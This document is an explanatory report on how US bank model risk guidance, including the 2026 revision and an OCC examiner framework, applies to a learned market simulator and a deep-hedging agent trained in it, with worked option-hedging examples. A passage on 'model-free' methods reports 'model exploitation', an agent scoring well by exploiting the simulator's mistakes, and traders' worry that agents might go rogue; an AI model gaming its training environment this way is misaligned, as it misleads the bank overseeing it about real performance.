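# Bank model risk management as a precedent for validating learned market models and the hedging agents trained in them

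## Model risk in banks and the training of a hedging agent

Banks run much of their business on quantitative models, which they use to score loan applicants, value derivatives, estimate how much a trading book could lose in a day and work out how much capital to hold against that loss. A bank can lose money if a model is wrong or if staff use it for something it does not fit. Controlling that danger is called model risk management, and US supervisors have published guidance on it since 2000. Its central part is validation, which means checking that a model works as expected for its intended use and finding its limits.

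To hedge is to hold assets whose gains offset losses on something else. Traders have long done this with formulas and their own judgment. A hedging agent is a newer tool, a trained program that chooses the trades instead. It usually learns over many practice runs in a simulated market, which can itself be a machine learning model fitted to past prices. In that case, a bank that wants to rely on the agent has two learned systems to check, and a flaw in the simulated market can lead to a flaw in the agent's trading.

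### Bank models and model risk

For most of the past fifteen years, the main US text on bank model risk was the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The 2011 guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies theory and assumptions to input data to produce quantitative estimates. A model's input component brings in the data and assumptions, its processing component turns them into estimates, and its reporting component puts the estimates into a form that managers can use. The inputs may even be expert opinion, as long as the output is a number. A model also doesn't need difficult mathematics. *Model Governance*, a 2005 article from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another federal bank supervisor, gives the example of a spreadsheet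 that estimates loan losses. The spreadsheet needs controls because its output feeds the bank's published accounts, even though it may not look like a model.

Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. The Federal Reserve and OCC trace it to two sources, error and misuse. Errors can enter at any stage from the choice of theory to the computer code, or come from bad data. Misuse means applying a model outside the conditions it was designed for, which can do damage even if the model is sound. Banks sometimes do this knowingly, when they apply an old model to a new product, and sometimes without noticing, because the market or their customers have changed. For a hedging agent, a simulated market with too few crashes would be an error. Using an agent trained on three-month options to hedge two-year ones would be misuse. Keeping an agent in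 use after the market had stopped resembling its training data would also be misuse, though harder to notice.

The 2011 guidance relies mainly on "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. Review can fail if any of the three is missing. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the model has little reason to look for faults, one who lacks the mathematics cannot find them, and one without standing in the bank may find faults that nobody fixes.

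Validation is where most of this challenge takes place, and the 2011 guidance divides it into three elements:

- Evaluation of conceptual soundness is a review of the model's design, its assumptions and the evidence behind them.
- Ongoing monitoring checks, after the model goes into use, that it still runs correctly and still suits the bank's products and markets, partly by comparing it with other models.
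- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what then happened; when the comparison covers a period that the developers did not use to build the model, it is back-testing.

Much of this predates 2011. The OCC's bulletin *Model Validation* (2000) already split a model into input, processing and reporting, and called for an independent review of the logic, a comparison with other models and a comparison of predictions with later events. The OCC issued it because several banks had seriously damaged their profits and reputations by relying on erroneous estimates of price or exposure, or by reading too much into a model's results. The agency knew of many more that had escaped large losses by luck. The bulletin also warned that staff could use a model to hide problems. A modest change in the assumed volatility of interest rates can raise the reported value of a derivatives position or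 lower its reported risk, and senior managers would be unlikely to notice.

In 2005 the FDIC still named that bulletin as the primary formal guidance on the subject. The 2011 guidance replaced it (OCC, 2011) and widened the scope from validation to the whole life of a model, including its development, its use and the bank's internal governance. The FDIC adopted the 2011 guidance in June 2017 (OCC, 2026), and in April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other agencies replaced it with revised guidance.

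### Hedging an option, and the error that remains

The example used throughout is a bank that has sold three-month call options on a US share index. The index stands at 100, and the options cover 1,000 units of it at a strike price of 100. After three months the bank must pay the buyers 1,000 times the amount by which the index exceeds 100, or nothing if the index has fallen. If volatility, the usual measure of the size of price swings, is 20% a year and interest is zero, the Black-Scholes formula of 1973 values these options at about 3,990. The bank receives that sum as its premium and takes on the risk of the index's movements.

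The standard defence is the delta hedge. An option's delta is its sensitivity to the price of the underlying asset, and the bank holds delta units of the asset for each option it has sold. Here the formula gives a delta of 0.52, so the bank buys 520 units of the index (in practice through futures or a fund). Suppose the index rises to 101 the next day. The options the bank owes are worth about 508 more and its 520 units have gained 520, so the bank is ahead by about 12. Delta has risen to 0.56, so the bank buys another 40 units and waits for the next day.

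Black-Scholes assumes that volatility is constant, that the bank can trade at every instant and that trading is free. Under those assumptions the hedge reproduces the payout exactly, but none of them holds. If each trade costs 0.05% of its value, trading those 40 units costs 2, and 63 such trading days, roughly one quarter, cost about 130, or 3% of the premium. If the bank traded more often, the hedge would follow the index more closely but cost more.

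Jumps do more harm than costs. Suppose the index instead drops to 95 before the bank can trade. The options lose about 2,130 in value, which helps the bank, but its 520 units lose 2,600, so it is down about 470. The bank should have held fewer units as the index fell, but it had no chance to sell. Real falls are usually worse, because the volatility implied by option prices tends to rise when share prices drop. If implied volatility rises from 20% to 25% on the same day, the options lose only about 1,260 and the bank loses about 1,340, a third of the premium. Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, gives this co-movement as the reason the full Black-Scholes hedge for an index call is often too large.

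Traders know all this and adjust the formula's answer by hand, which is hard to automate. According to *Deep hedging and the end of the Black-Scholes era*, a Risk.net article, JP Morgan tried in 2008 to automate the hedging of one derivatives portfolio with the standard sensitivities but soon gave up, because the strategy needed constant manual correction for trading costs and other frictions.

### Deep hedging

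Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, proposed a different starting point. They did not correct the formula. They wrote down the bank's final profit with the costs included, simulated a large number of possible markets, and let a neural network search for the trades that made the profit least risky. The final profit is

$$PL_T = -Z + p_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \delta_k\,(S_{k+1}-S_k) - C_T(\delta)$$

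Here $T$ is the options' expiry date, $Z$ is the payout the bank owes then, $p_0$ is the cash it received at the start, and $n$ is the number of trading periods. $S_k$ is the price of the hedging asset at trading date $k$, and $\delta_k$ is the number of units the agent holds from that date to the next, so the sum is the hedge's total gain or loss. $C_T(\delta)$ is the total cost of changing the holding. In the running case, $n$ is about 63 and $S_k$ is the index level. If the index ends at 104, the payout is 4,000. If the hedge has gained 60 and trading has cost 130, the bank finishes with 3,990 − 4,000 + 60 − 130, a loss of 80.

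The profit differs from one simulated market to the next, so training needs a single number to improve. That number is a risk measure, written $\rho$, which takes the whole spread of possible results and returns the amount of cash that would make the position acceptable. Training looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\; \rho\Big(-Z + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \delta_k^{\theta}\,(S_{k+1}-S_k) - C_T(\delta^{\theta})\Big)$$

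where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights of the neural network and $\delta^{\theta}$ for the holdings it chooses. The premium $p_0$ has dropped out because a fixed sum of cash shifts the risk by the same amount whatever the agent does. Buehler and colleagues ask that $\rho$ be convex, which means in effect that it rewards diversification.

Many risk measures start from value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio is forecast to exceed with only a small, stated probability. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is one million dollars, it expects to lose more than a million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. By 2005, VaR models determined how much capital some large banks held against trading losses. The Federal Reserve and OCC use VaR as their example of back-testing. The bank counts the days on which its loss exceeded the forecast and checks whether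 those days cluster. A well-known limitation of VaR is that it does not measure how large the losses beyond the threshold will be.

In their first experiment Buehler and colleagues therefore used expected shortfall, which averages the losses beyond the threshold. With 10,000 simulated quarters and a level of 95%, it is the mean loss over the worst 500. It also has a form that suits machine learning:

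$$\rho(X) = \min_{w}\Big\{\,w + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(-X-w,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

$X$ is the final result, $\alpha$ is the level (0.95 here), $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the simulated paths, and $w$ is a threshold that is trained along with the network and settles at the VaR. Because the expression is an average with one term per path, the computer can work on a small random batch of paths at a time. It calculates how a slight change in each weight would have altered the average over the batch, moves the weights a little in the better direction, and draws another batch.

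The policy, the function that turns the agent's observations into actions, was small in these experiments. The task ran over 30 trading days with one trade a day. Each day had its own network with two hidden layers, which took in the latest market information and the current holding and returned a new holding. The networks had roughly 13,000 weights in total, which is very few by the standards of modern AI but still too many for a person to read as one reads the Black-Scholes formula. With trading costs, the trained hedge beat the standard solution on new paths from the same simulator that had produced the training paths. This shows that the method can solve the problem it is given, but not how well that problem matches a real market.

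Later work has changed the objective. Fathi and Hientzsch (2023), in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Deep Trajectory Based Stochastic Control Agents*, scored their agents at every step on the mean and variance of each period's gain or loss. Zernikov's agents are penalized for each day's loss and get almost no credit for a gain on another day. These choices produce different hedges. An agent under Zernikov's rule can do better on its own score while the ordinary variance of its results gets worse, as happened in his 2023 test year. A validator therefore has to begin with the objective the developers chose, because whether an agent "works" depends on it.

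### Where the practice runs come from

The running case shows why developers want a simulator. The bank has daily data for 2010 to 2019, about 2,520 trading days. A three-month option lasts about 63 trading days, so the data contain only 40 separate quarters, while Buehler and colleagues used 256 paths for a single adjustment of the weights. *Adversarial Deep Hedging* (2023) also notes that historical market data are often limited and that deep-learning generators of financial time series can be adapted to supply the paths.

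A hedging agent can be trained on historical data alone. Zernikov drew 20,000 overlapping practice episodes of 21 days each from past S&P 500 option prices. But two 63-day quarters that start a day apart share 62 days, so an agent trained on overlapping periods sees the same few crises repeatedly and may memorize their details. A market model can instead generate a new quarter whenever training requires one.

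It cannot generate new evidence. A million simulated quarters would still rest on the forty observed ones and the developers' assumptions. The ten years of data in the running case also leave out the 2008 crash and the 2020 COVID shock.

The equations of a hand-written market model show its assumptions. In Black-Scholes, prices move by random percentages whose typical size is constant and set by one number, the volatility. The Heston model, which Buehler and colleagues used, lets the variance of prices move at random too. Its main settings are the long-run level of the variance, the speed at which the variance returns to that level, the size of its random swings and its correlation with the price. They set the long-run variance at 0.04, which is a volatility of 20%, and the correlation at −0.7, so that volatility tends to rise when the price falls. Anyone who reads the equations can see what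 both models leave out, such as sudden jumps in the price.

A learned market model replaces the equations with a neural network. In a typical design, the network takes in recent prices and random noise and outputs the next day's move. Training adjusts its weights until the generated paths resemble the historical ones by some statistical measure. Developers built such simulators for hedging early on. *Deep Hedging* (2021), which shares its short title with the 2018 paper, cites two: *Learning to Simulate Equity Option Markets*, by Bai and colleagues (2019), and *A data-driven market simulator for small data environments*, by Buehler and colleagues (2020). A network can learn patterns that nobody thought to write down, but its assumptions aren't written down either. No equation shows whether it can produce a 10% fall in one day, so this has to be tested.

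Such a simulator is what AI researchers call a learned world model, a model fitted to data that predicts how an environment will develop and respond to actions. Robots and game-playing programs also train in world models because practice in the real environment is slow, scarce or dangerous. Market simulators are unusual in that, in most hedging studies, the agent's trades do not move prices. Fathi and Hientzsch state this assumption openly and call it common. The agent's trades then affect only its own holding, costs and profit. The assumption is probably harmless for a bank that trades a small amount of a large index, but for a large position in a thin market it is an error that validation should catch. Buehler and colleagues show how to add the effect of trades on prices, and they describe the effect of trading one instrument on the price of another as the real challenge.

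Both the 2018 paper and Fathi and Hientzsch describe their methods as "model-free", which can mislead. They mean that the training algorithm uses only the paths and not the equations behind them, but the paths still come from a model. Fathi and Hientzsch, who worked in Wells Fargo's corporate model risk group, say that the generator could be a traditional model or a trained one, and they leave the performance of their agents on observed market data to future work. Deep hedging therefore removes the pricing formula from the hedge but uses a market model in training, which moves the model risk into the simulator. Heavily optimizing an agent's score there may produce a strategy that scores well because of the simulator's mistakes, a problem that researchers call model exploitation.

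### What banks do now

Most of the public record on real use concerns JP Morgan. WatersTechnology's *JP Morgan Turns to Machine Learning for Options Hedging* describes how the bank began using machine learning to hedge part of its book of plain index options, which is close to the running case. Buehler, then a senior analytics manager there, said the main gain was speed, which let the bank quote larger volumes. The article also mentions possible savings of up to 80% on hedging costs for some derivatives.

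The bank then turned to products that are harder to hedge. *JP Morgan testing deep hedging of exotics* reports that in October 2021 the bank began tests on cliquets, which are options whose terms reset on a fixed schedule. The network was trained on simulated data, and the bank hoped to go live within months. *JP Morgan quants are building deep hedging 2.0* describes work on a version that would hedge any book of options, whereas the existing engine had to learn one book at a time. Less is public about other banks, but Fathi and Hientzsch wrote in 2023 that several banks and other institutions had started to apply data-driven hedging, and that model risk was among the main worries they heard from traders and quantitative staff.

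A bank can also stop using a deep-learning model after adopting it. JP Morgan replaced a different deep-learning system, which placed foreign-exchange orders, with simpler models that it could explain to clients. WatersTechnology's *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* gives complexity and trouble interpreting the data as the reasons.

All of this predates 2025, and there is little public evidence of banks using hedging agents in 2025 and 2026. The trade press has turned to language models. Parsons (2026), in *Next-gen FX*, describes banks that use them to answer requests for currency quotes and to analyse clients, which is a different job from choosing a hedge. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders think agents able to replace them are far off, partly because an agent might go rogue. Alexander and Xiao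 (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise some scepticism about banks' claims of AI adoption, since there is no agreed definition and no good way to measure the return. Some banks may well run hedging agents without disclosing it, but how many do so, and with how much money, is unknown. The running case is therefore best read as a plausible use, not as a description of any one bank.

Research prototypes are plentiful and give a better idea of what such agents can do. François, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) trained a hedging agent in a joint simulator of S&P 500 returns and index option prices. They then tested it on historical data from 2020 to 2023, which is a harder test than new paths from the same simulator. The agent consistently beat a standard hedge that corrects for delta and for changes in delta.

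*Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning* (Lucius, Koch and colleagues, 2025) reports a more modest result. Its agent adjusts an exposure to the S&P 500 and learned from data up to 2017. From 2020 onwards, it earned a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 0.50 after costs. The margin of error excluded zero but overlapped with that of holding the index, and the paper does not claim that the agent outperformed the index. In the final version, the agent trades only every 25th day.

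Zernikov examined the trained policies by retraining his agents for each test year from 2015 to 2023 and comparing them with a Black-Scholes hedge recalculated every day. The agents usually held a smaller hedge than Black-Scholes prescribes, for the reason that the fall to 95 illustrates, and in most years this reduced the bad outcomes. In 2022 the smaller hedge lost money in adverse daily conditions. In 2023, when the link between share prices and volatility was unusually weak, it made the results more variable than those of the Black-Scholes hedge. Zernikov set trading costs to zero, so the gains come from the correction to delta alone. He also compressed the networks into short formulas that a person can read and trade on. These formulas kept much of the advantage but also the weakness in difficult years.

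Trading agents built on language models differ from hedging agents. A hedging agent protects a position by choosing how many units to hold each day. A language-model agent reads news and company reports, calls other software, and typically tries to make a profit. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed these systems and found that most of them look for trading signals, and few combine this with portfolio construction, execution and risk control. Most of the evidence on order execution comes from backtests, replayed history or dry runs.

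Liu (2026), in *SOTA*, trained a language model to choose among option strategies on nine large US shares and an S&P 500 fund. The model returned 18.3% over a six-month test, but −2.7% over the same period when Liu left news in the input during reinforcement learning.

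## Deciding which guidance applies

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a joint text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance excludes "generative" and "agentic" AI but defines neither term. Since then, the difference between a hedging agent and a trading agent built on a language model has mattered to US bank supervisors. A bank that owns a learned market model and an agent trained in it therefore has to decide whether the guidance covers each one before it can plan a validation.

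### The 2011 and 2026 guidance compared

The 2011 guidance no longer has any standing, but many banks built their validation departments around it. The table shows what has changed.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates | The same, but only if complex and based on statistical, economic or financial theory |
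| Banks addressed | All banks under the Federal Reserve and OCC; FDIC banks from 2017 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Legal force | Guidance, in the form of things banks "should" do | Guidance, with a statement that non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism |
| Annual review | At least once a year for every model | No fixed interval |
| Independence | Validators generally separate from developers and users | Enough independence to stay objective, whatever the organization chart |
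| Inventory | Something every bank should keep | "Common industry practice" |
| Limits on use | A standard tool for the risk that validation cannot remove | A possible control when a bank uses a model before validating it |
| AI | No mention | Generative and agentic AI out of scope, other AI models in scope |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists the narrower definition of a model among the main changes. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, so the loan-loss spreadsheet that the FDIC treated as a model in 2005 might no longer count as one. A neural network clearly meets the complexity requirement. The *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, by the consultancy Management Solutions, notes that the basic method of validation remains, since the agencies kept all three of its elements.

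The agencies now put more weight on materiality, which depends on a model's exposure (how much business relies on its output) and its purpose. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than identify it and watch for changes. In the running case, if index points are dollars, the 1,000 units behind the options are worth $100,000, and the standard hedge loses about $1,340 on the day the index falls to 95 and volatility rises. On a book of 100 million units, worth $10 billion, the same day would cost about $134 million. The same agent would be trivial for the first book and material for the second. The agent's purpose raises its materiality in both cases, because the agencies generally see more risk in models that manage a bank's financial exposures.

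The consultancy CRA (2026) expects measuring exposure to take many banks significant effort, including banks that think they already know which of their models are material.

### What the promise of no criticism means

The agencies state that non-compliance with the 2026 guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory criticism means the formal findings that examiners write up after an inspection, such as "matters requiring attention", which the bank's management then has to fix. The agencies had already told examiners not to criticize a bank for non-compliance with any guidance, in 2021 regulations that a footnote to the statement cites. Under those regulations, examiners may still refer to guidance for examples of sound practice.

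The same footnote still lets the agencies act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. That phrase is US banking law's general standard for conduct that exposes a bank to abnormal danger of loss. Suppose the bank let its agent trade the $10 billion book without ever testing the agent on real prices. An examiner could not object merely because the bank had skipped outcomes analysis. The examiner would have to show that trading so large a book this way endangered the bank, which is harder to do before a loss than after one.

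The protection the footnote offers also depends on how readily examiners use it. In October 2026, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called for the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

Formal status is also a poor guide to how banks treat such texts. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office found the 2011 guidance to be a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That law determines which texts agencies must send to Congress, so the finding didn't make the guidance enforceable. But examiners will probably keep asking, as the article argues, what a bank tests and who challenges the results. Some requirements are binding, such as the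 back-tests in the capital rules for trading models.

### Whether the market model is generative AI

The third footnote of the 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models, with the agencies explaining that these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for these models under their own risk management and governance practices. The guidance does apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

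A literal reader would probably put the learned market model outside the guidance because it counts as generative. In machine learning, a generative model learns the distribution of its training data and produces new samples from it, as the market model does with prices. The market model also fits the similar definition in a 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which described generative AI as models that emulate the structure and characteristics of their input data to generate synthetic content.

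But this reading has odd results. Banks have simulated price paths for decades to value derivatives and estimate VaR, including with hand-written models such as Heston. A bank that replaces Heston with a trained network still uses the paths for the same job. The agencies' stated reason for the exclusion also fits a small simulator poorly, since one trained on 2,520 days of prices need not change once the bank has finished it.

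A discussion from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics lists five properties that distinguish generative AI from earlier banking technology, including machine learning. Users can instruct it in ordinary language, it is a black box, it shows emergent behavior, it can carry out tasks, and it makes the bank depend on outside suppliers. The market model in the running case clearly has only the black-box property, which non-generative neural networks also have.

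The narrower reading is therefore better here, and the market model most likely falls under the guidance. A different design could change the answer. For example, if the bank rented a large pretrained model from a vendor and prompted it with news reports to generate price paths, the simulator would have most of the five properties.

### Whether the hedging agent is agentic AI

Part of the difficulty with "agentic" is that "agent" has two meanings. Researchers in reinforcement learning call any program an agent if it observes an environment and acts in it. People who speak of agentic AI usually mean a system that breaks a goal into steps, picks software tools and carries out the steps with little supervision, typically with a language model at its core. A hedging policy picks no tools, and after training it gives the same output for the same inputs.

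The opposing argument is based on autonomy, which is much of what worries supervisors about agentic AI. If the bank connects its hedging agent to the order system, the agent trades with the bank's money and nobody approves the trades. In the framework for examiners it published in November, the OCC warns that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The OCC evidently applies the word "agent" to more than language models.

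If autonomy alone decided whether the guidance applies, a bank could avoid it by removing a safeguard. Suppose a hedging agent proposes a holding each day and a trader places the order. Few people would call that arrangement agentic, so the guidance would apply. If the bank then removed the trader, the network's weights would stay the same and the risk would go up, yet the guidance would no longer cover the agent. The agencies can hardly have intended that. A fixed policy that does one numerical task probably belongs inside the guidance even when it trades by itself, though the text doesn't rule out the opposite view. The case for inclusion would be weaker for an agent that kept learning from its live trades, because its behavior could change after the bank had validated it.

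The lexicon of technical terms at the end of the OCC's framework cannot settle what three agencies meant in April, because the OCC alone wrote it, in November, for its examiners. It is still the obvious place for a bank to check its reading.

### Whether a trade is a quantitative estimate

A more basic doubt is whether the agent is a model at all. Under the 2026 definition, a model turns input data into "quantitative estimates". An estimate is of some quantity in the world, and later events can show how far off it was. If the index rises to 101 and the agent chooses to hold 540 units, 540 is an instruction, and nobody will ever observe a true holding to compare it with. On this view, the market model meets the definition, but the agent is only software that the bank built using the market model.

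The same objection applies to the Black-Scholes hedge, though, and no bank would deny that Black-Scholes is a model. With the index at 101, its delta of 0.56 becomes an instruction to hold 560 units. The agent's holding of 540 units is an estimate in much the same sense, since it approximates the holding that would minimize the chosen risk measure in the training market. The agencies also define a model as a "method, system, or approach", which is broad enough to cover the market model, the training procedure and the policy together.

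The exclusion for deterministic, rule-based software does not cover a policy trained to minimize expected shortfall. That exclusion applies only where no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies the software's design or use, and such a policy rests on all three. The short formulas into which Zernikov compressed trained policies are harder to classify. A trader could type one into a spreadsheet, where it would look like the simple arithmetic that the agencies exclude. But training would have determined the formula, so any flaw in the training data or the market model would still affect the trades.

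The OCC's 2021 handbook on model risk made such arguments less important. As quoted by the anonymous website State of AI, it advised that AI outside the definition of a model should still get risk management in proportion to the function it supports. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, lists the handbook among the rescinded texts, though the advice remains sensible.

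If a bank accepted every argument for exclusion except the one about generative AI, the guidance would cover its market model but not its agent. That split would be a poor basis for validation, because some of the agent's most likely faults come from the market model. The agencies describe assessing dependencies among models as sound practice. The bank would do better to apply the model risk principles to both parts as one system and treat the agent's freedom to trade as an additional risk. This adds only modest work, because a bank that leaves the agent out must still devise controls for it and, as CRA points out, should be able to explain which of its quantitative methods it counts as models.

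### The OCC's framework for examiners

Banks that the OCC supervises also have the agency's *Super Intelligence* (2026) to consider. It was issued on November 4 and gives examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI in trading, lending, payments and other ordinary business.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Executive Order 14434 told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, for whatever US law already defines as AI. The order exempted old rules and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, so the legal meaning may still change. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies still wrote "AI". Anyone looking for bank guidance now has to search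 for both terms.

The change of name has not narrowed what the term covers. The definition in the US Code includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A market model makes predictions and a hedging agent makes decisions, so the OCC's term "Super Intelligence" covers both, even if the agent's policy has only 13,000 weights.

The OCC groups sixteen components of risk management under six pillars. The right-hand column of this table applies them to the running case.

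| Pillar | Matter for the examiner | In the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Hedge three-month index options, and no other product |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit | Size of the book, and the cost of reversing a bad trade |
| Control | What prevents unsafe actions | Approval of trades, model validation, checks on data |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | A named executive and a trading desk |
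| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | A return to the standard delta hedge |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Test results, records, internal audit |

The framework's principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. The OCC suggests that banks may classify a system by those consequences, by how much authority they have given it and by the degree of human oversight, with less weight on its technical sophistication. This test is more useful for the hedging agent than the footnote in the April guidance because it does not depend on what kind of AI the agent is. An agent that sends its own orders for a $10 billion book would rank high. The same network would rank lower if a trader approved each order, which a person would have time to do at one trade a day.

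The OCC keeps a link to model risk management but loosens it. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, some model risk principles "may be instructive" for SI. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their model risk work to a system's possible consequences, its rate of change, how much its output varies for the same input, and its reliance on outside or constantly updated models. Most of these reasons apply weakly to the running case, because the bank built the agent itself and can freeze it, and a frozen policy gives repeatable answers. The consequences of failure still apply, and for a large book they are a reason for more validation.

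The data governance component is also relevant because it covers new data that a system creates, including synthetic data such as the simulated quarters on which the agent was trained. A bank that kept records of its ten years of historical prices but not of its simulated paths would have no record of most of the data the agent learned from.

None of this binds banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Examiners also should not treat super intelligence as a separate category of risk. But Morrison Foerster observes that the text gives banks insight into what examiners may consider, and a bank with an agent in live trading would be unwise to ignore it.

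The OCC also says that the model risk principles in the April guidance apply to SI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is "more applicable" to the rest. A national bank therefore can't escape attention by arguing about whether its system is generative or agentic, because its examiner has a document to apply in either case.

### The other agencies and the promised consultation

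The framework covers only banks the OCC supervises, mainly those with a national charter. State-chartered banks answer to a state agency and either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and neither federal agency seems to have published an equivalent framework.

The Federal Reserve has explained how it reads the exclusion. In a speech on May 1, Bowman (2026), its vice chair for supervision, said AI tools were evolving much earlier than many had expected. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that she described the new guidance as applying narrowly to traditional models and basic AI applications, and that she expected other risk management practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI. "Basic" is vague, but it fits a small hedging network better than a trading system built on a language model. Bowman also called for an assessment of whether the Federal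 Reserve's AI guidance is "fit for the future".

In April the agencies announced that they would issue a request for information "in the near future", which the OCC described as covering model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The request would let banks and researchers press for definitions, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The agencies have already proposed new guidance on third-party risk and, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), extended the comment period in November. That guidance could matter to a bank that buys its market model instead of building it.

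Examiners had already begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six unnamed sources who described a growing effort to contain the risks. State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, now have a set of questions, documents and risk tiers from their umbrella group, which Pape (2026) describes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

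### The dispute over the exclusion

The best defence of the exclusion is practical. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article from June 2026, argues that validation before first use is nearly impossible for many new AI tools. Vendors update the models continuously, the inputs shift, and employees find uses the developers never anticipated. A detailed framework would soon be out of date, and in the meantime a bank might go without tools it needs against attackers who face no such delays. On this account, banks keep all their other duties, so the exclusion does not excuse inaction.

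Banks had pressed for something like this. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told the White House that outdated supervisory frameworks were delaying AI tools for fraud detection, cybersecurity and risk management, according to *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. The group has an interest in lighter supervision, but its complaint is plausible for language models, which fit badly into a process designed for credit scores.

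Critics mostly accept that the old framework fitted language models badly, but they object that the agencies removed it without replacing it. The American Banker article that cites the Government Accountability Office makes this argument, and adds that agents often work in chains, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input and an error can spread. Under the 2011 guidance, each model had a named owner and an independent validator, and the article finds no equivalent for a chain of agents. It also cites a Deloitte survey in which close to three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had mature governance for them. The survey covers companies in general, so it is weak evidence about banks, which have had model validators for years.

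Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that some state attorneys general want Congress to step in, while federal agencies have moved in the opposite direction and spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, takes a middle position, arguing that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

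The OCC's framework appeared after all of these articles. It answers part of the criticism, but it covers only the OCC's banks and does not bind them. The exclusion's defenders argue that a system is hard to validate when it changes after deployment and people use it in unforeseen ways. This is the best reason for the exclusion, but it does not apply to a hedging agent with a frozen policy for one kind of option. Such an agent does not change after deployment and has one known use, and the bank can test it for as long as it likes before the first trade. The defenders' own argument is therefore a reason not to extend the exclusion to these agents.

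### The UK and Canada

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has avoided most of these questions by defining a model more broadly. Its supervisory statement *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and applies to UK-incorporated banks with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements. The PRA defines a model as a quantitative method that processes input data into quantitative or qualitative output, so a trade counts as output whether or not it is an estimate. The statement has no exception for generative or agentic AI. The PRA also expects a senior manager to take overall responsibility for model risk.

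Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) goes further and names AI and machine learning methods in its definition of a model. Its final Guideline E-23, published in September 2025, takes effect on May 1, 2027, for insurers as well as banks. A US bank that used the same hedging agent in British and Canadian subsidiaries under these rules would have to validate it for those subsidiaries anyway, so it would save little work by arguing that the agent needs no validation in the US.

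## Recording the parts in a model inventory

A model inventory is a bank's list of its models, with enough detail for someone outside the development team to see what each one is for and who is responsible for it. Validators plan their work from the list, so a model missing from it will probably go unchecked. In the running case, the bank must decide how many entries to make, because the "hedging agent" that a trader sees is only one of several parts.

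### What an entry contains

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted each inventory entry to state the model's purpose, the products it was designed for, its actual or expected usage and any restrictions on use. The entry would also list the inputs and their sources, any component models, and the outputs and their intended use. It would name the people responsible for development and validation, give the dates of completed and planned validation work, and state how long the bank expected the model to remain valid. Each business line could keep its own inventory, but someone also had to maintain one for the whole firm, to help the bank assess its total model risk.

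The OCC's rescinded 2021 handbook suggested further fields that are useful for learned systems, including the version number, the type of technology, whether the bank built or bought the model, and whether one model's output is another's input ("model dependency"). The handbook also recommended an inventory of quantitative tools that are not models.

The 2026 guidance describes an inventory only as common practice and does not list the fields it should contain. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say an effective inventory holds enough information to understand model risk, for individual models and in aggregate. A bank with a working inventory has little reason to shorten it, and the older lists of fields are still good checklists.

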